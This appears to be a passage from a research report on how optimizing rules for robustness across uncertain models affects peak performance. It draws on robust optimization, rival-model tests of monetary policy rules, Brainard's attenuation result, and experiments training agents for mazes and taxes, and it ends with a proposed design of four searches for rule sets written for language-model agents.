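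Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim made "the price of robustness" a standard term in 2004. They studied optimization problems with many uncertain inputs, each within a known range. Their parameter Γ is the number of inputs that may take their worst values at once. It ranges from 0, which gives no protection, to the total number of uncertain inputs, which gives full protection. In one example, the goal is to choose the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, when each item's weight may be off by up to 10 percent. Full protection reduces the value of the load by 5.5 percent. Protecting against about 37 weights taking their worst values reduces it by 1.54 percent, and the chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 0.57 percent.

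Protection lowers peak performance so little because the errors are independent and partly cancel out. A fall in the multiplier lowers the return on every token at once, so nothing cancels out. The method would better suit a rule set that depends on many separate payoffs, such as the prices of many goods.

### Where the cost comes from

Even a perfect search can't find one fixed action that is right in two games that call for opposite actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when an agent can't see which game it is in, its average regret is the sum of its shortfall from the best single policy for that mix of games and the regret of that best policy, which they call irreducible. If m is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.75, always contributing 6.67 tokens has an average regret of 1.67. The best fixed amount for this mix is 10 tokens, which has an average regret of 1.25, so 1.25 of the 1.67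 is irreducible. The other 0.42 is the extra average regret the designer accepts in return for a smaller worst-case regret.

If agents can see m, the conditional rule is best in every game, and both parts of the loss disappear. A designer who writes a fixed rule for agents that could have observed the payoffs therefore gives up peak performance needlessly. When the information is noisy or late, some loss remains from test contributions and from the rounds lost before an alarm.

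When the search budget is limited, testing each candidate on more games lowers peak performance even if the games don't conflict. Kumar and colleagues' budget covered about 90 candidate rule sets at two runs each. At 12 games each, it would cover only 15, or about five iterations of the search. Their winning run was still improving long after that point, so the shorter search would probably have returned a weaker rule for every game, including the expected one. More computation would prevent this loss.

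### Interest-rate rules in rival economies

Economists have compared peak performance and robustness for decades, using rules written as formulas that a central bank could follow to set interest rates. Under a typical rule, the bank raises the short-term rate when inflation is above its target or when output is above the level the economy can sustain, a difference called the output gap. Economists disagree about which model of the economy is right, so they test a rule designed for one model in the others. The results come from simulations of the US economy, not from countries that tried the rules.

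Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, used four such models. Their simple rule has three parameters: the weight on the previous quarter's interest rate, the response to inflation, and the response to the output gap. For each model, they searched for the settings that kept inflation and output steadiest without making interest rates more volatile than they would be under a rule estimated from actual policy. They then let the rule respond to more information.

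Rules with more parameters did little better than simple rules in the models they were designed for. In one small model, rules with eight parameters were almost no better than rules with three. In another, rules with 12 parameters, which could respond separately to consumption, investment, inventories and government spending, gave a visible but modest improvement. Levin and colleagues also tested two of these 12-parameter rules in other models. The rules performed fairly close to the best simple rules in one model but much worse in another. Simple rules designed for the Federal Reserve's staff model came close to the best simple rules in all three other models.

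In all four models, the best weight on the previous interest rate was close to 1, so a change in the rate tends to last. People in these models look ahead, so if they expect a small rise to last, long-term interest rates also go up and spending falls right away. Fixing the weight at exactly 1 barely reduced performance in three of the models.

The economist Thomas Sargent suggested that these reassuring results might only reflect how similar the models were. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore included a model in which people form expectations only from the past. The other two were a purely forward-looking model and a mixed one. They measured a rule's loss as

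variance of inflation + λ × variance of the output gap + φ × variance of changes in the interest rate.

The table shows the percentage by which each rule's loss exceeded the lowest possible loss in each model, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. All the rules have three parameters.

| Rule | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forward-looking model | 4 | 48 | Unstable |
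| Best for the mixed model | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| Best for the backward-looking model | 50 | 32 | 1 |
| Lowest average loss | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 27 | 10 | 89 |

"Unstable" means the economy's swings grow without limit. For comparison, the loss from actual US inflation, output and interest rates was about 125 percent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

The rule for the forward-looking model gives the previous interest rate a weight of 1.5, while the rule with the lowest average loss gives it 0.6. The second rule avoids instability, and its loss is only modestly higher than that of the best three-parameter rule for each model, by 21 percent in the forward-looking model, 5 percent in the mixed one and 10 percent in the backward-looking one.

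The worst-case criterion gives a much less attractive compromise. The mixed economy is volatile under any rule, with a lowest possible loss of 19.5, compared with 11.3 in the backward-looking economy. The worst-case rule reduces the loss in the mixed economy from 22.5 to 21.5 but increases it in the backward-looking economy from 12.7 to 21.5. Of the five rules in the table, the one with the lowest average loss also has the smallest maximum regret, 3.0 compared with 10.2 for the worst-case rule.

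How much performance the compromise gives up also depends on the central bank's goal. If the bank puts no weight on output (λ = 0), the compromise's average loss is 57 to 75 percent above the best possible, depending on φ. With λ at 0.5 or more, it is 14 to 24 percent above. In the backward-looking model, a central bank can influence inflation only through output, so it has to respond strongly to the output gap, but in the other two models, a bank that cares only about inflation does best if it hardly responds to the gap.

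Levin and Williams explain these differences with "fault tolerance", which describes how slowly the loss grows as a parameter moves away from its best value. A compromise gives up little performance if the loss is nearly flat around the best setting in each model and the flat regions overlap. The public goods game has no flat region, because each token changes welfare by the same amount. Before choosing a robustness criterion, a designer could check fault tolerance by changing one number in the rule at a time and measuring how quickly the score falls in each game. This check can miss problems that arise only when several numbers change together.

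The study also shows a danger in preparing only for small errors around one model. Marc Giannoni had searched for rules that would still work if the parameters of the forward-looking model were somewhat wrong. His robust rules made interest rates even more persistent than the best rule for that model did. Such rules cause instability in the backward-looking model, so protecting against small parameter errors made the harm from having the wrong model worse. A designer who draws an ambiguity set tightly around one game could run into the same problem.

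### Later tests of the compromise

The compromise did reasonably well in five models other than the three used to find it. Its loss in those five was 5 to 52 percent above the best possible, again with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. But all five include some forward-looking behavior, so this was not the hardest test. Levin and Williams also assume that the central bank measures the economy without error and never learns which model is right. Learning might reduce the extra loss, while measurement errors could change which rule is best.

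Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland, in *Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion*, tested rules that the Federal Reserve had published in its regular reports. One of them, a first-difference rule, starts from the previous interest rate and adjusts it for inflation and changes in unemployment. It did very well in forward-looking models but led to infinite volatility in output and inflation in backward-looking ones. They also cite a search over 100 rules in which the best response was 1.0 to inflation and 0.3 to the output gap in one model, but 0.1 to inflation and 1.0 to the gap in the other.

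Cochrane and colleagues also object to the first-difference rule because it starts from the actual previous interest rate, so any departure from the rule carries over into the next quarter's starting point. They compare this to a dieter who resolves to eat no more donuts than yesterday. Agents told to "contribute at least as much as last round" would carry a mistaken contribution forward in the same way.

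A rule can also be robust to wrong parameter values but not to a wrong model. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005) found in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models* that a simple rule for stabilizing wages nearly matched the best policy and still worked when the model's parameters changed. But the best policy itself was very sensitive to how the model represented wage contracts. This is a reason to test rules for agents on new kinds of games as well as new payoff values.

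### Smaller interventions and stronger ones

The economist William Brainard argued in 1967 that policymakers who are unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Suppose a designer wants to raise contributions by 4 tokens with a subsidy. Each unit of subsidy raises them by k tokens, where k has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If k were certain to be 1, the right subsidy would be 4. A designer who wants to minimize the average squared miss instead chooses

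4 × mean of k / (mean of k² + variance of k) = 4 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 3.2,

where "mean of k²" is the square of the mean. The smaller subsidy falls short on average, but it also reduces the variation in the result, because uncertainty about k matters more when the subsidy is larger. It lowers the average squared miss from 4 to 3.2. The cost of this caution is that contributions rise by only 3.2 tokens if k really is 1.

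The best subsidy also depends on the criterion here. If k can be 0.5 or 1.5, a subsidy of 4 misses the target by 2 tokens either way. A subsidy of 3.2 misses by 2.4 tokens when k is 0.5 and by 0.8 when k is 1.5. A designer who wants to minimize the largest miss would therefore stay with 4.

Even under Brainard's formula, uncertainty can call for a stronger intervention when a policy works best in the situations that need it most. Suppose contributions need to rise by 8 tokens when k is 1.5 and not at all when k is 0.5. The average need is still 4 tokens, but the subsidy with the smallest average squared miss is now 4.8.

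Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can have the same effect. Suppose contributions are 4 tokens too low, and the designer can raise them by *a* tokens for a penalty of *a*². The remaining shortfall adds a penalty equal to its square this round. It is then multiplied by ρ and carried into the next round, where its square is added again. If ρ is certain to be 1, the best value of *a* is 2.67. If ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the best value rises to 3, because doubling the shortfall increases the penalty by more than eliminating it would reduce it.

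Caution can also fail when agents respond only above a threshold. Selfish agents, for example, keep their tokens unless the fine for doing so is large enough, so a compromise fine set slightly too low has no effect.

### What the agent experiments show

In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training for robustness did little visible harm to performance on ordinary mazes. They tested the same agents on ordinary mazes and on rare mazes that reveal whether an agent pursues a wrong goal. Agents from all the training methods did well on the ordinary mazes, except in the key world when training had included no ordinary mazes. Agents trained with regret-based methods usually did better than the others on the rare mazes.

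The drawback of regret-based training was its longer computing time. It took about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese worlds, compared with 40 for domain randomization, and 110 minutes in the key world, compared with 60. The extra time went into finding and testing mazes, since the researchers kept the amount of experience used to update the agents constant. In the dish world, training with domain randomization for substantially longer made the agents only slightly more robust.

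In tax experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the robust tax scored 3 percent lower with the original agents than a tax trained only on those agents. In their abstract, they report a 15 percent improvement in welfare even with unfamiliar agents, but that figure matches the gain over no taxes for the original agents. For the unfamiliar types, the gain ranged from 1 to 23 percent.

In the smaller game with random payoffs, robust training more than doubled the planner's score against the original type of agent. Ordinary training must therefore have fallen well short of the best policy for those agents. One likely reason is that the same agents can settle into several stable patterns of behavior, and a planner trained on one pattern can do badly when another appears, even though the agents' payoffs haven't changed.

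The table summarizes the main studies relevant to the trade-off. Only those with "yes" in both of the last two columns can show how much searching for robustness reduces peak performance.

| Study | Result | Searched for robustness? | Peak and robustness measured for the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, grid world | Evolved rules beat human-written ones in the original game | No | No, peak only |
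| Gallego | Two-level search beat other searches on new seeds | No | No, peak only |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Evolved rules came first at m = 1.5 and last at 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Colas and colleagues | Programs led by 33% in the original setting and by 12–49% in altered ones | No | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues, rival factions | Both sides scored about the same at every multiplier, with new rules each time | Only against opponents | No |
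| Chen | Random elimination had the smallest maximum regret but was not the safest rule for any model | No, compared five fixed rules | Yes |
| Trott and colleagues | Learned pandemic policies beat real ones under most changes | No | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, taxes | Peak 3% lower, largest shortfall smaller | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, random payoffs | Higher scores against both original and hostile agents | Yes | Yes |
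| Dennis and colleagues | Regret-based training did best in unfamiliar mazes | Yes | No, new mazes only |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Good scores in ordinary mazes, usually better ones in rare mazes | Yes | Yes |
| Beukman and colleagues | Staged training improved ordinary games without raising worst-case regret | Yes | Yes |
| Rutherford and colleagues | Training on half-solved games helped in general and in the hardest mazes | Yes | Yes |
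| Bayrak and Bichler | Robust auction earned more once the least favourable distribution made up 32.4% of the mix | Yes | Yes |
| Levin, Wieland and Williams | Complex rules gained little at home and sometimes lost much more elsewhere | No, tested rules in rival models | Yes |
| Levin and Williams | Compromise raised the loss by 5–21% at home and avoided instability | Yes | Yes |

The studies with two yeses concern trained agents, taxes, auctions and interest rates, and none tests a written rule set for language-model agents. For such rules, Niranjani and colleagues show only the harm that a lack of robustness can do.

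A designer could measure the missing figure with four searches, testing each winning rule set at m = 1.5. The first search would use only that multiplier. The other three would draw multipliers from 0.75 to 1.5:

| Search | Can agents see m? | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| A: only m = 1.5 | Yes | Original number of simulations |
| B: varied m | No | Same number of simulations as A |
| C: varied m | Yes | Same number of simulations as A |
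| D: varied m | Yes | Same number of candidates as A, with more simulations |

The difference between B and C would show how much missing information lowers performance, and the difference between C and D would show the effect of having fewer candidates. In theory, D should match A, because the conditional rule loses no performance at 1.5. If D still scored lower than A over several searches, the designer should check whether agents were misapplying the condition.
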